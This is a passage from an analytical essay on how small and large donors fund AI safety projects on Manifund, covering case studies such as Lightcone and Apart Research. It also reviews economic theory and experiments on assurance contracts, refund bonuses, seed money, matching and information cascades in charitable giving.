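The median gift was $100. Small donors gave a larger share of the money here than at AI Safety Camp, where they supplied less than 3%. The largest gift, $24,628, looks like Lightcone's share of a matching pot rather than a gift from a donor who chose Lightcone, because it is an odd sum and arrived straight after a long run of small gifts. In 2024 Lightcone took part in EA Community Choice, a $200,000 Manifund round for projects serving the effective altruism community. An anonymous funder paid for the round, and *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* describes this person only as a committed member of the community who wanted to give it a voice. Manifund has also experimented with quadratic funding,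 in which a matching pot rewards projects more for the number of their supporters than for the size of the gifts.

If so, small gifts were 23% of what individuals gave directly. But the round may have funded some of those gifts too. Manifund describes giving users small sums to donate as one of its experiments. Habryka's account received an $800 deposit in the same period and gave $750 to Lightcone and $50 to another project. One regrantor who gave $50 said that donating seemed to be in the spirit of the round. Of the 77 small gifts, 66 came before the apparent match. The other 11 came afterwards and totaled $1,093, even though Lightcone was then running a big end-of-year appeal on its own site.

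Small donors mostly wrote about gratitude. One gave $20 to show others that tiny gifts were fine. Another thought the project was useful and gave $100 as a vote of confidence, but doubted that it was the best use of extra money. Chen gave $5,000 to cover the previous two years of LessWrong and Lighthaven, which he valued at $200 a month to himself.

Among Lightcone's larger funders, private individuals gave before regrantors did. The $82,000 was in place before four regrantors gave $10,000 in June 2025, $75,000 in December and $50,000 in January 2026. Lightcone's total was then $238,000, so other donors had added only about $21,000 over the same period.

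Manifund is also a secondary source of donations for Lightcone. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, on the donation site Every.org, had raised $1,457,155 of a $2 million goal, about six times the total on the Manifund page. Small donors who wanted to support LessWrong had a more obvious place to give, so their share of the Manifund total is a poor guide to their share of Lightcone's income.

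### Apart Research and the SB 1047 documentary

Apart Research runs research hackathons and fellowships that help newcomers to AI safety produce publishable papers. Its 2025 emergency appeal sought $954,800, and its existing funds would last only until June. In an early version of the appeal, Apart Research (2025) had raised $346 towards a $10,000 minimum. In a discussion titled *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, one reader asked why the minimum was so high when the fundraiser was moving so slowly, and said that regrantors often gave $1,000 or $2,000 to campaigns like this.

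Then Richard Ngo, a regrantor, gave $100,000, ten times the minimum. Two other regrantors together added $15,000, and a fourth gave $50. The project raised $135,000 in total, about $20,000 of it from people outside the regranting programme. Ngo's grant appears to be the earliest of the regrants, but small gifts came first, and they depended on the total reaching the $10,000 minimum. When the total was $346, reaching the minimum would have taken more than 90 further gifts of $100.

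The documentary about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, raised its money differently. The film-maker, Michaël Trazzi, had planned to finish it in six weeks for $55,000, but according to Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*, it took 27 weeks and cost $157,000. Trazzi received about $143,000: $119,000 through the project's Manifund page, $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and $4,000 that a regrantor had given to another of his projects.

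Much of the $119,000 came from private donors giving thousands of dollars. Chen, who headed the platform, gave $10,000 of the first $16,000, which he described as a personal donation. This is a different sort of early support from a stranger's. One private donor gave $6,000, $3,000 and $4,140 in quick succession and another $10,000 about two months later, totaling $23,140. Another gave $5,000. These three people account for about a third of the money.

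None of the 146 regrants in the 2025 cycle went to the film's page, though regrantors may have given before April 2025. One person gave $23,140, nearly a fifth of the film's Manifund money, in three medium-sized gifts and one large one. Someone looking only at gift sizes could easily miss that these came from the same donor.

### What the records cannot separate

Even the comments do not always show whose money a regrantor gave. When Chen gave $5,000 to Lightcone, another donor asked whether the money was his own. Chen replied, in the thread on Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, that his account balance combined a $50,000 regrantor budget with personal money from his time at Manifold. He thought the distinction mattered less than it seemed, because the regrantor budget was "pretty interchangeable with 'Manifund funds'". Combining the money is reasonable for someone who runs the site,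 but it means an outsider cannot place the gift in either category.

The regranting index may also include private gifts. Manifund described the 2025 budgets as $100,000 or more, yet two regrantors on the index gave $100 each in the whole cycle, one of them in two gifts of $50. They may have been using up money left over from earlier or giving their own. The sums are trivial, but private gifts from more active regrantors would be impossible to spot. Regrantors can make small gifts too, so a gift under $1,000 on a project page does not prove that a small donor contributed.

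A small gift also does not prove that the donor has little to give. A researcher who had given Lightcone $3,250 through another charity in 2023 added a token $100 on Manifund, with a long comment explaining why the forum mattered. Applicants are also among the smallest donors. Trazzi's account, for example, shows gifts of $1, $10, $20 and $40 to other causes.

Manifund's totals count only money that reached projects, so they leave out offers returned to donors when a proposal fails. In 2023 the open call drew 150 proposals, while the site made 54 grants in all, some of which began with regrantors. A proposal with $20,000 from a regrantor will usually reach its minimum, but one with 15 offers of $50 usually will not unless the applicant has set the minimum very low. The totals therefore understate how much small donors try to give, though they are right about how much projects receive.

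There seems to be no comparable count of donors after the 40 from 2023, and Manifund does not seem to have published a median gift for the platform. The public donor lists come from projects with a following, so they are useful for finding small donors but not representative of the whole site.

### A rough estimate for small gifts

If gifts under $1,000 made up between 3% of the $2.8 million remainder in 2025, as at AI Safety Camp, and 16%, as at Lightcone, they would have totaled about $80,000 to $450,000, or 1% to 8% of everything donated on Manifund that year. The rest of the remainder, some 40% to 45% of the year's money, would have come from gifts of $1,000 or more, outside funding rounds and investments.

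The low end seems more likely. The remainder includes money that small donors had no part in, and Lightcone's 16% is due in large part to a subsidised round and an unusually large group of regular users. In 2023, donors outside the top ten together gave less than 2%, which also supports the low end.

Small projects could raise the estimate if they depend heavily on small gifts, as a proposal with a $500 minimum may well do, but there would have to be a lot of them. Adding one percentage point to the 2025 share would take $59,000 in small gifts, or 59 projects each raising $1,000 entirely from such gifts. Manifund funded 144 projects in total that year.

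## What theory predicts about refundable pledges and visible early gifts

Gifts under $1,000 probably make up only a few percent of the money on Manifund, so if they matter much, it is because they affect what other people do. A small offer might help a proposal reach its minimum, or it might persuade a larger funder to consider it. Economists have modeled both effects and reached fairly definite conclusions about when an early pledge is worth making and how much a later funder should infer from it.

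### Free riding and lost causes

AI safety research is largely a public good, meaning that people who never paid for it benefit as much as those who did. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much they want such a good (quoted in economist Alex Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, Marginal Revolution, 2026). Someone who pretends not to care still gets the good if other people pay, which is called free riding. Charitable donors can do something similar for unselfish reasons, by holding back from a project that others will probably fund and spending the money elsewhere.

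Free riding is only part of the problem. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok 1998) describes a town that must build a six-foot dike before the river floods, because a lower one would be useless. The table shows one townsperson's payoffs from staying out and joining in under different rules. The numbers are Tabarrok's, except the bonus of 10, which is illustrative.

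| Rule | If others hold back: stay out / join | If others join: stay out / join |
|---|---|---|
| People just start building | 0 / −100 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if enough people join | 0 / 0 | 950 / 900 |
| Work starts only if everybody joins | 0 / 0 | 0 / 900 |
| Everybody must join, and those who join get a bonus if the plan fails | 0 / 10 | 0 / 900 |

If people just start building, each townsperson does better by staying out, whatever the others do. If the others build, the townsperson saves 50 by free riding. If they don't, there is nobody to free ride on, and joining means losing 100 on a dike that won't hold. Tabarrok asks the reader to imagine a town where everyone refuses on principle to free ride but nobody knows this about their neighbours. The dike might still never be built, because even a very public-spirited person doesn't want to work on a lost cause.

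An assurance contract removes the risk of contributing to a project that fails for lack of support. The mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up, so nobody risks the 100. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman published a well-known version in 1989, in which people choose how much to pledge and get their money back if the total falls short of the cost. They assumed that everyone knows how much everyone else values the good. If its total value exceeds its cost, there are stable outcomes in which the pledges add up to exactly the cost, so each pledger knows the plan would fail without them.

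Manifund's offers work much like this, except that donors know little about each other. They are closest to the table's second rule because a proposal needs a certain amount of money but not any particular donor's, so donors can still free ride.

### When a $500 offer is worth making

Whether a refund should change a donor's decision depends on four quantities. Let d be the size of the gift, p0 the chance that the project reaches its minimum without the gift, and p1 the chance with it. Let V be the number of dollars that would have to go to the donor's next favourite cause to please them as much as the project going ahead.

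A donor who makes no offer can expect p0 × V. A donor who makes a refundable offer pays only if the project goes ahead, so they can expect p1 × (V − d). Without refunds they pay in any case and can expect p1 × V − d. Comparing these gives the conditions for giving:

- with refunds, (p1 − p0) × V > p1 × d
- without refunds, (p1 − p0) × V > d

Suppose a project has a minimum of $15,000 and a donor is thinking of offering $500. The donor considers every total from other people between $0 and $30,000 equally likely, so the project has a 50% chance of reaching its minimum without the donor. With the $500, it needs only $14,500 from everyone else and its chance rises to 51.7%, so the gift makes the difference one time in 60. The offer is worth making if the donor values the project being funded at more than $15,500 with refunds, or more than $30,000 without them.

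| Donor's guess at what others will offer | p0 | p1 | V needed with refunds | V needed without refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything up to $20,000 | 25% | 27.5% | $5,500 | $20,000 |
| Anything up to $30,000 | 50% | 51.7% | $15,500 | $30,000 |
| Anything up to $60,000 | 75% | 75.8% | $45,500 | $60,000 |

In this example, the refund always lowers the bar by $14,500, the amount other people must contribute. That reduction is large for a doubtful project and modest for a popular one. The donor who offered money to AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition, despite not understanding why others were staying away, was reasoning along these lines.

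The calculation treats money above the minimum as worthless, though in practice it usually buys something. V should also be net of the value of whatever the other donors would have done with their returned money, which is a form of displacement. And on Manifund the refund comes back as a balance to give away, not as cash. If a donor thinks a dollar of that balance is worth only 80 cents, the $15,500 in the middle row becomes $18,400, but refunds still help that donor a great deal.

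### What refunds leave unsolved

Refunds make it safe to pledge, but they don't give anyone a reason to go first. Suppose the dike needs a pledge from everybody and two people stay out. Neither can save the plan by joining alone, so neither has a reason to join. For a town of 25, Tabarrok counts more than 33 million stable outcomes, only one of which gets the dike built. (The count wrongly includes the 25 cases in which one person holds out, since that person would gain by joining, but this hardly changes the total.) If pledging also takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall, only two stable outcomes remain: everybody pledges or nobody does. People who expect the plan to fail don't make the walk, which causes it to fail.

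To pledge on Manifund, donors have to spend time reading the proposal and have their money tied up until the deadline. They can see the running total, which should help them coordinate. But it also gives them a reason to wait, because a donor who holds off until the last few days gives up very little and learns whether the project still needs them. If most donors do this, a proposal will look unpopular for weeks even when many people are willing to fund it. AI Safety Camp's first two appeals, for example, both looked weak in January and went on to clear their minimums.

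Refunds also protect donors only when a project falls short of its minimum. Suppose a donor wants only the $40,000 version of a project, but the applicant has set the minimum at $15,000, as the camp did for its eleventh edition. The donor thinks others might offer anything up to $60,000. If the minimum were $40,000, offering $500 would make sense for any V above $20,500. With the lower minimum, the donor will often pay for a version they didn't want, so V has to be above $45,500. That is closer to the $60,000 they would need with no refund.

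Once a project is live, each gift is final. A donor who wants to be sure the $40,000 version will be funded can only wait to give until the total gets close. If everyone does this, the waiting problem returns, and refunds no longer reduce it.

### Paying donors when a project fails

Tabarrok's solution, which he calls a dominant assurance contract, is to pay people who pledge to a plan that fails. The organiser announces a price, the number of people who must accept, and a bonus. If enough people accept, each pays the price and the organiser produces the good. Otherwise nobody pays, and everyone who accepted collects the bonus. In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok uses the example of a good that is worth $100 to each person and costs each of them $80. If too few others pledge, a pledger collects the bonus, and if enough do, the pledger comes out $20 ahead.

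When the plan needs everybody to pledge, pledging is what economists call a dominant choice, meaning it is better than staying out whatever the others do. So everybody pledges, and the organiser never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compares this with deposit insurance, which can prevent bank runs without ever paying out, because depositors who trust it have no reason to run.

The argument is weaker when the plan needs only some of the people to accept. If it needs 60 out of 100, exactly 60 accept and 40 ride free in each of Tabarrok's stable outcomes. The organiser still produces the good, so the bonus solves the waiting problem but not the free riding. A commenter on *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* (2023), a LessWrong post promoting these contracts, makes the same objection, and it seems right.

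Tabarrok also considers the case where nobody knows how much others value the good. If the values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the group is large, a profit-seeking organiser's best contract succeeds only about half the time. The bonus must also be roughly as large as the pledge, because no single pledge is likely to matter and the bonus has to make up for the risk of having to pay.

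The result is similar for the invented project. A $50 bonus on the $500 offer would lower the required V only from $15,500 to $14,050. The bonus would have to be about $534 to make the offer worthwhile to someone who didn't care about the project at all. A smaller bonus is enough when other people are likely to give less (about $190 in the first row of the table), but that is also when the organiser is most likely to have to pay it.

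Organisers do end up paying refund bonuses. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* found only four attempts outside the laboratory, one of which succeeded. In *Dominant Assurance Contract Experiment 2*, Panickssery describes an earlier offer to review a book if ten people each sent $20, and to give each sender $25 back if fewer did. Nine people sent money, and Panickssery lost $45.

The LessWrong post was itself a test, in which its author asked for $629 to spend a month building a website for these contracts. It raised nearly three times as much, helped by a mention from Tabarrok. The author couldn't explain why people kept giving after the target had been met, and the theory doesn't either, since those donors had no chance of a bonus and weren't needed to reach the target. They may have given because they liked the idea and wanted more of it, as many Manifund donors do after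 a project goes live.

Readers of the post also raised practical objections. Traders might look for projects that were going to fail and pledge just enough to collect the bonus without helping them reach their target. An organiser just short of the target might secretly make up the difference to avoid paying the bonus. Several readers thought the offer looked like a scam, and one asked whether it was legal.

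Manifund lists "dominance assurance contracts" among the mechanisms it has experimented with, but it doesn't seem to have reported which project used one or whether that project reached its minimum. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether bonuses suit AI safety funding.

Manifund has described a related experiment, without a bonus, in more detail. Its first impact certificates let investors buy shares in a project immediately. For projects connected with Astral Codex Ten's grants programme, Manifund switched to what it calls assurance contract auctions, in which bids go through only if they cover the founder's minimum costs by a set date. Under the rules in Manifund's *Impact certificates*, the shares go to the bidders who value the project most highly. In early 2024 investors funded 12 projects to their minimums this way, for about $50,000 in total. The same grants round gave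 $1.35 million directly to 33 other projects. Manifund concluded that certificates hadn't led to better funding decisions and that it had been hard to interest investors, so refunds evidently don't create demand where there is little.

A bonus on an ordinary Manifund proposal would also need a funder. If the invented project promised 10% and stopped at $14,000, it would owe its donors $1,400 despite having raised nothing. Manifund or a wealthy backer could cover this, and a backer who wanted the project to happen might find it a cheap way to encourage others. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, consider paying the bonus only to people who pledge early. This should cost less than a bonus for everyone, and it rewards the people who solve the waiting problem.

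### Choosing the minimum

A low minimum can leave an applicant with too little money to do the work well, while a high one can force them to return money that would have been enough. Suppose an applicant needs $15,000 to do the work properly and is equally likely to raise any amount up to $30,000. With a $5,000 minimum, they have a one in three chance of raising between $5,000 and $15,000, which obliges them to do something but isn't enough to do it well. With a $25,000 minimum, they have a one in three chance of having to return between $15,000 and $25,000, which would have covered the work.

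A higher minimum protects donors better, as in the $40,000 example, and can make each offer more likely to be decisive. In Tabarrok's model, a profit-seeking organiser sets the required number of people slightly above the number expected to accept, because that is roughly where each person's acceptance is most likely to be decisive. A charity isn't trying to raise as much as possible from its donors, so the natural minimum is the smallest sum with which the applicant would really go ahead.

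The minimum also has to be believable. If donors expect the applicant to get more time or find another way to carry on, missing the deadline is not much of a threat. Manifund gave AI Safety Camp two extra weeks, which may have taught some donors that deadlines can move. An applicant with a rich backer who will fill any gap can set a high minimum at little risk, but small donors who suspect this have less reason to give.

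### Why announce a gift?

The calculations so far include only the offer's own amount, but other people see the offer and may respond, and their response can matter more than the money. In the example where others might give anything up to $30,000, the $500 donor needed V to be above $15,500. If the offer encourages someone else to add $500, that threshold falls to $8,000. If it leads others to give $250 less, because the project now seems to need them less, the threshold rises to $30,500.

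The standard theory of public goods predicts the second response. If everyone already knows how good a project is, later donors give less when they learn of an early gift, and the early donor, expecting this, gives less too. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, starts from the fact that fundraisers often announce past gifts, even though this theory implies that doing so reduces giving.

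Vesterlund's explanation is that donors usually don't know how good a charity is and have to spend resources to find out. If the fundraiser keeps gifts secret, investigating helps only the donor's own decision. Announcing the first gift makes investigating more worthwhile for the first donor, who knows that others will judge the charity by that gift. In some of the model's stable outcomes, a good charity raises more than it would if everyone had known its quality from the start.

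A project can raise more money when only the first donor knows how good it is. Suppose two donors can each give $100, and each $100 given is worth $0, $75 or $150 to each of them, depending on the project's quality. They start out thinking these values equally likely. If both learn that the value is $75, neither gives, because a $100 gift returns only $75 to the giver, although both would be $50 better off if they both gave. Now suppose only the first donor learns the value. On seeing a gift, the second donor can rule out $0 but can't tell whether the value is $75 or $150. The average is $112.50, so the second donor gives too. The first donor foresees this and gives even when the value is $75, because the two gifts together bring the first donor $150 of benefit for $100.

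*After You* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2003) studies donors who choose the order in which they give. Either everyone gives at once, or the informed donors give first and the uninformed follow. Donors give more to the public good when the informed go first, because the followers copy them and the leaders take that into account.

These predictions depend on the lead donor knowing something about the project. Spending four hours checking a project, at $50 an hour, adds 40% to the cost of a $500 gift but only 0.5% to the cost of a $40,000 one, so we would expect large donors to do most of the investigating. People who already know a project well, such as former participants in AI Safety Camp, don't need to spend this time. Their small gifts may be stronger evidence of a project's quality than the amounts suggest, although those who liked the programme are more likely to give.

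The leader's gift also has to cost the leader something. In the model, leaders give their own money, whereas a regrantor usually spends someone else's. Regrantors' grants are still evidence that a project is good, because regrantors give up the chance to fund something else and their names are on the page. A refundable offer is weaker evidence than a gift to a live project. Donors may make an offer because they think the project is good, or because they are willing to join if other people think so, as the puzzled donor to AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition apparently was. The refund makes it safe to go first, even for people who haven't made up their minds. A bonus would make offers even less informative, though an applicant who put up their own money to pay it would be showing some confidence.

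An early gift can also bring in other donors even if it reveals nothing about the project's quality. *Seeds to succeed?* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2011) sets out an argument by the economist James Andreoni about projects with fixed costs, such as a building that is useless until it is finished. If donors act at the same time, they can get stuck with nobody giving, even when they all want the project. A large announced gift can solve this. Suppose no donor would pay more than $2,000 towards a $15,000 project, so nobody will fund it alone. Once a lead donor has promised $13,500, any one of the others would pay the remaining $1,500.

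A Manifund proposal with a $15,000 minimum goes ahead only if it raises that much, so a big early offer can encourage later funders in two ways. It can show them that someone serious thinks well of the project, and it can make the project likely to happen. Gifts made only for the second reason are not further evidence that the project is good, though they look the same on the page.

### Copying

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 how sensible people can copy each other and ignore their own information. Suppose people decide one after another whether to back a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private opinion that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier people did but not what they thought. The first person follows their own opinion. The second does the same if their opinion agrees with the first person's choice. If it disagrees,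 the evidence is evenly balanced, and the second person tosses a coin.

If the first two people both give, the third should give too, even with an unfavourable opinion, because the two earlier gifts together outweigh it. Later donors therefore learn nothing from the third person's gift, so the fourth person is in the same position as the third, and so on. This is an information cascade. Cascades can also run the other way, with everyone passing because the first two did.

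With these numbers, a cascade is wrong about a quarter of the time, however many people join it. If 25 people instead announced their opinions without seeing anyone else's, the majority would be right 98% of the time. A research award abstract on Grantome, a database of grants, describes a version of the model for charitable giving, in which donors with unreliable private information learn from past gifts and a cascade is likely. According to the abstract, in earlier models, where anyone who investigates learns the truth, the fundraiser has no reason to announce more than one gift because the first reveals all there is to know.

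Manifund's funders choose how much to give as well as whether to give, so a cascade there should be less complete than in the model. Someone with doubts may copy an earlier funder but give $1,000 instead of $20,000. Still, a page that lists three funders does not show how many of them decided independently, which can matter more than the total number of funders.

Suppose one in five proposals is good, and a careful funder backs 60% of the good proposals they review and 20% of the others. Each independent endorsement then triples the odds that a proposal is good. Three raise the odds from 1:4 to 27:4, an 87% chance. If the second and third funders just copied the first, only the first endorsement is evidence, and the odds are 3:4, a 43% chance.

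| What happened behind the three endorsements | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|
| Three independent judgements | 87% |
| One judgement, and two funders who each had an even chance of copying it | 57% |
| One judgement and two copies | 43% |
| Three independent judgements, while five other funders looked and passed | 17% |

The last row shows why it matters that Manifund lists offers but not refusals. In this example, a funder who looks at a project is twice as likely to pass if it is bad, so each refusal halves the odds that it is good, and five refusals more than cancel three endorsements. In reality, many people pass because they have run out of money or don't know the subject, which makes their refusals less informative, and a visitor can't tell how many people looked.

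Refusals can overlap too, as when one evaluator's opinion of AI Safety Camp counted at both SFF and LTFF. Funders can also make the same mistake without copying each other, if they all rely on the same claims in the proposal. Even three separate judgements would then justify less than 87% confidence.

Written reasons help because they show later funders opinions as well as choices. If the second regrantor writes that they spoke to the applicant's former colleagues, a reader can count that as new evidence, but if they write that they trust the first regrantor, the reader knows not to count the first regrantor's judgment twice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also pointed out that cascades break easily because they rest on so little evidence. In the example, if the other two funders had copied the first, one independent refusal with its reasons posted in the comments would lower the chance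 that the project is good from 43% to 27%. After three independent endorsements, the same refusal would still leave the chance at 77%.

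## Experiments on refunds, lead gifts and crowd judgement outside Manifund

Economists have tested several of these predictions by changing one part of a fundraising appeal for a random share of recipients, so a clear difference in giving can be attributed to that change. Most of these experiments used mailed appeals to thousands of people, who gave $10 to $50 if they gave at all. A Manifund proposal may have a few dozen donors, many of whom know the field, and one of them may give $20,000. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over to Manifund than its size.

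### Refunds and seed money in one appeal

List and Lucking-Reiley tested refunds and lead gifts together in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002). In late 1999, on behalf of a new environmental policy centre at a local university, they wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida that had incomes above $70,000 and a record of giving to charity. They randomly divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer.

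They told each group that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price as seed money, a lead gift announced before the public appeal. They promised half the groups a refund if the group fell short, and told the other half that the centre would then spend the money on its other running costs. The last two columns combine the groups with and without a refund offer.

| Seed money | Still to raise | Raised without refund offer | Raised with refund offer | Share who gave | Average gift |
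|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | 3.7% | $16 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | 6.4% | $26 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | 8.2% | $40 |

The refund offer raised total gifts from $2,492 to $3,017, or 21%. It didn't attract more donors (92 people gave without it and 91 with it), but the average gift was larger. A single gift of $250 accounts for nearly half the increase, which would have been 11% without it. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2020), a later paper that shares an author, describes the refund offer as having had no discernible effect. That seems a little too harsh, because the increase in gift size, though small, was statistically significant when List and Lucking-Reiley combined the three comparisons.

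The theory gives some reason to expect this. Donors without a refund offer were not risking the whole value of their gift, because the centre would still have spent it on something useful. In laboratory games, where money given to a failed project is usually lost, researchers have mostly found that refunds increase giving, and one pair of researchers found a larger effect when the target was high. The Florida results loosely fit this pattern, since the refund offer had its largest proportional effect (88%) in the groups furthest from the target, though that comparison rests on only 37 gifts.

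The refund offer also left the centre with less money. Two of the three groups offered refunds missed their targets, so the centre returned $1,242 and kept $1,775. It kept all $2,492 from the groups without a refund offer. List and Lucking-Reiley concluded that a fundraiser who expects a weak response might do better without refunds.

The refund is probably worth more to donors on Manifund than it was in Florida, at least when the minimum is the smallest sum the applicant needs to do anything useful. A donor considering $5,000 also has more reason to read the terms than someone sending $20 to a university. But neither point is evidence that refunds bring in people who would otherwise give nothing.

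In controlled experiments described in *Redistributing Funds across Charitable Crowdfunding Campaigns* (2017), Rick Wash and Jacob Solomon found that donors were more willing to back risky projects when they would get their money back if the project missed its funding goal. This made funding somewhat less efficient, because donors spread their money over too many projects. Manifund has the same problem in principle, because it has many proposals open at once and a limited number of donors. Regular users who read each other's comments should find it easier than strangers in a laboratory to settle on the same few projects.

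### Seed money and the reasons it works

Seed money had a much larger effect than refunds. The groups with $2,000 in seed money gave 5.6 times as much as the groups with $300. More people gave, and their average gift was larger. As the seed money rose, the number of gifts under $10 fell from 21 to 6, while the number over $20 rose from 13 to 69.

Raising the seed money by $1,700 brought in an average of $1,340 more in other donations from each group, or about 79 cents per extra dollar of seed money. The return was almost the same for the first $700 of that increase as for the remaining $1,000. This ratio depends on the centre having written to 500 households, and a larger mailing would presumably have produced a better one. We can't use it to predict what a $10,000 offer on Manifund would attract.

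It is less clear why the seed money worked. If it only helped donors coordinate, as in Andreoni's argument, it should matter less to people offered a refund, since refunds are supposed to help with that too. But the seed money still raised giving nearly fivefold among them. List and Lucking-Reiley therefore found Vesterlund's idea that early gifts signal quality more promising.

The experiment can't confirm this, because groups with more seed money also had less left to raise. A $40 gift is more likely to decide whether a group reaches its goal when it needs $1,000 than when it needs $2,700, whatever the donor thinks of the charity's quality. The letters also didn't name the source of the seed money, so readers could hardly tell whether anybody had examined the project. The names and comments on a Manifund page should make a first offer more informative, whether that helps or hurts the project.

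List and Lucking-Reiley expected giving to fall again if the seed money came close to the whole price. On Manifund, a first offer sometimes covers the whole minimum, as Chen's did for the Civitech proposal. The Florida experiment tested seed money only up to two-thirds of the price, so it is a poor guide to what happens after such an offer.

### Bonuses for failed projects

Most of the evidence for Tabarrok's refund bonuses comes from laboratory experiments. For *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, Cason and Zubrickas (2019) built a small crowdfunding platform on which the bonuses were proportional to the pledges. When participants could choose among several projects, the bonuses substantially increased the share that succeeded, and the gains outweighed the cost of the bonuses.

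Tabarrok then joined them to test bonuses that went only to people who pledged early, and announced the result in Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021). Cason and colleagues found that these bonuses worked about as well as paying a bonus to everyone, and cost less. The bonuses could raise the success rate by 50% or more. In a more recent experiment, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas tested whether offering a bonus can signal that a project is strong. People with strong projects are less likely to have to pay the bonus, so they should be more willing to offer it, and investors should favour them. The results supported this.

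These findings seem sound for people like the participants, who typically know in advance how much cash a funded project will be worth to them, and whose problem is mainly coordination. Donors to AI safety research often don't know whether a project is worth anything, and a bonus can't help them find out unless the applicant stands to lose money. If Manifund or a wealthy backer paid the bonus instead, donors would learn what the backer thought of the project's chances, which is a different signal from the one in the experiment.

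### Matching offers and well-known backers

*Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested fundraisers' long-held belief that a more generous match attracts more money. The experiment involved 50,083 past supporters of a liberal American civil-liberties organisation. A third received an ordinary letter, and the rest were told that an unnamed fellow member would add one, two or three dollars to each dollar they gave, depending on the letter.

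The match increased the share of people who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the amount raised per letter by 19%, not counting the match itself. Based on the published standard errors, the true increase in the amount raised per letter could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to nearly 40%. The size of the match made no difference. The three rates raised 94 cents, $1.03 and 94 cents per letter.

Almost all the effect came from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where the match raised 55% more per letter. The match had no effect in states that had voted for John Kerry. (Karlan and List's 2020 paper describes this the wrong way round.) Karlan and List suggest that political surroundings affect how people respond. That may be so, but the pattern comes from a single mailing and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

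If a one-for-one match works as well as a three-for-one match, donors can't be responding mainly to the lower price of doing good. They may take the match as a sign that somebody trusts the charity, or they may just notice the letter more. In their 2020 paper, Karlan and List tried to isolate the first explanation by varying who offered the match. Working with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms, they wrote to 61,466 people who had never given to it. Every letter offered a two-for-one match, which came from the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation in half of the letters and from an anonymous donor in the other half. A second experiment, with TechnoServe's past donors, compared the Gates match with no match.

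| Who received the letters | Offers compared | Share who gave | Raised per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,083 past donors to a civil-liberties group | No match / anonymous match | 1.8% / 2.2% | $0.81 / $0.97 |
| 61,466 strangers to TechnoServe | Anonymous match / Gates match | 0.84% / 1.06% | $0.31 / $0.44 |
| 51,971 past donors to TechnoServe | No match / Gates match | 0.47% / 0.86% | $0.16 / $0.28 |

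Naming the foundation increased the amount raised by 42%. It also increased giving after the match ended: 0.70% of those who saw the name gave in the following years, compared with 0.53% of the others. People who had already given to one of two poverty charities backed by the foundation responded about five times as strongly as everyone else, for whom the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Karlan and List attribute this to poverty donors being more likely to know what the foundation does, and a survey they commissioned found that such donors are more familiar with it. However, people chose which charities they gave to, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

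Their tests of whether the Gates Foundation's name changes beliefs about a charity's quality gave weaker results. In a national survey, 27% of people who read a description of TechnoServe rated it very good or excellent. The share was about seven percentage points higher among those told that the foundation was a large donor, but the average rating on a five-point scale barely changed. The gain came only from people who had not been told that the foundation had researched the charity first. If donors value the name because they assume somebody has done the research, saying so shouldn't have removed the effect.

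In another experiment, visitors to the rating website Charity Navigator saw a list of child malnutrition charities, with or without a label saying that the Gates Foundation had picked them. The labelled list raised more than twice as much per visitor, but visitors were no more likely to give. Fewer than 0.01% of the roughly one million visitors gave, so the result is based on about 80 donors, and a few large gifts could have produced most of the difference.

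The finding that the name matters mostly to people who know its owner seems the most relevant one for Manifund. Regular users know the better-known regrantors and what they have funded before, so a regrantor's name could influence them as the Gates name influenced poverty donors. A newcomer may learn nothing from it. But regular users can often judge a proposal for themselves, so they have less to learn from the name. A regrantor is also usually one person making decisions alongside another job, whereas the Gates Foundation has a large staff.

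The effects would also be small in absolute terms at this scale. If 200 people read a proposal and 5% of them give, a 26% increase in the number of donors, as in the first TechnoServe experiment, means two or three more people. That would be hard to notice on a single page, though it could matter to a proposal that is $500 short.

Other researchers have found mixed results on matching. As Karlan and List recount in the two papers, Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found in 2011 that plain seed money raised more than a match, while Uri Gneezy and colleagues found in 2014 that the two did about equally well. Stephan Meier found that a match temporarily increased students' giving, but they gave less afterwards, leaving no overall gain. In a 2011 experiment by Karlan, List and Eldar Shafir, matches increased giving by recent supporters but reduced it among lapsed ones. An appeal that relies on matching,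 like AI Safety Camp's third, may therefore partly bring forward gifts that supporters would have made later.

Most of these studies involve people giving less than $50. *A Glimpse into the World of High Capacity Givers*, by Levin, Levitt and List, reports an experiment on more than 5,000 rich potential donors to the University of Chicago's business school. Signals of the programme's quality influenced how much they gave, while the price of giving mattered little. Unlike typical small donors, they responded by giving more but not by becoming more likely to give, and they often took longer to respond. Similarly, Karlan and Daniel Wood added a few paragraphs about a scientific evaluation to one charity's appeal and found no effect on average, because larger past donors gave more and smaller ones gave less.

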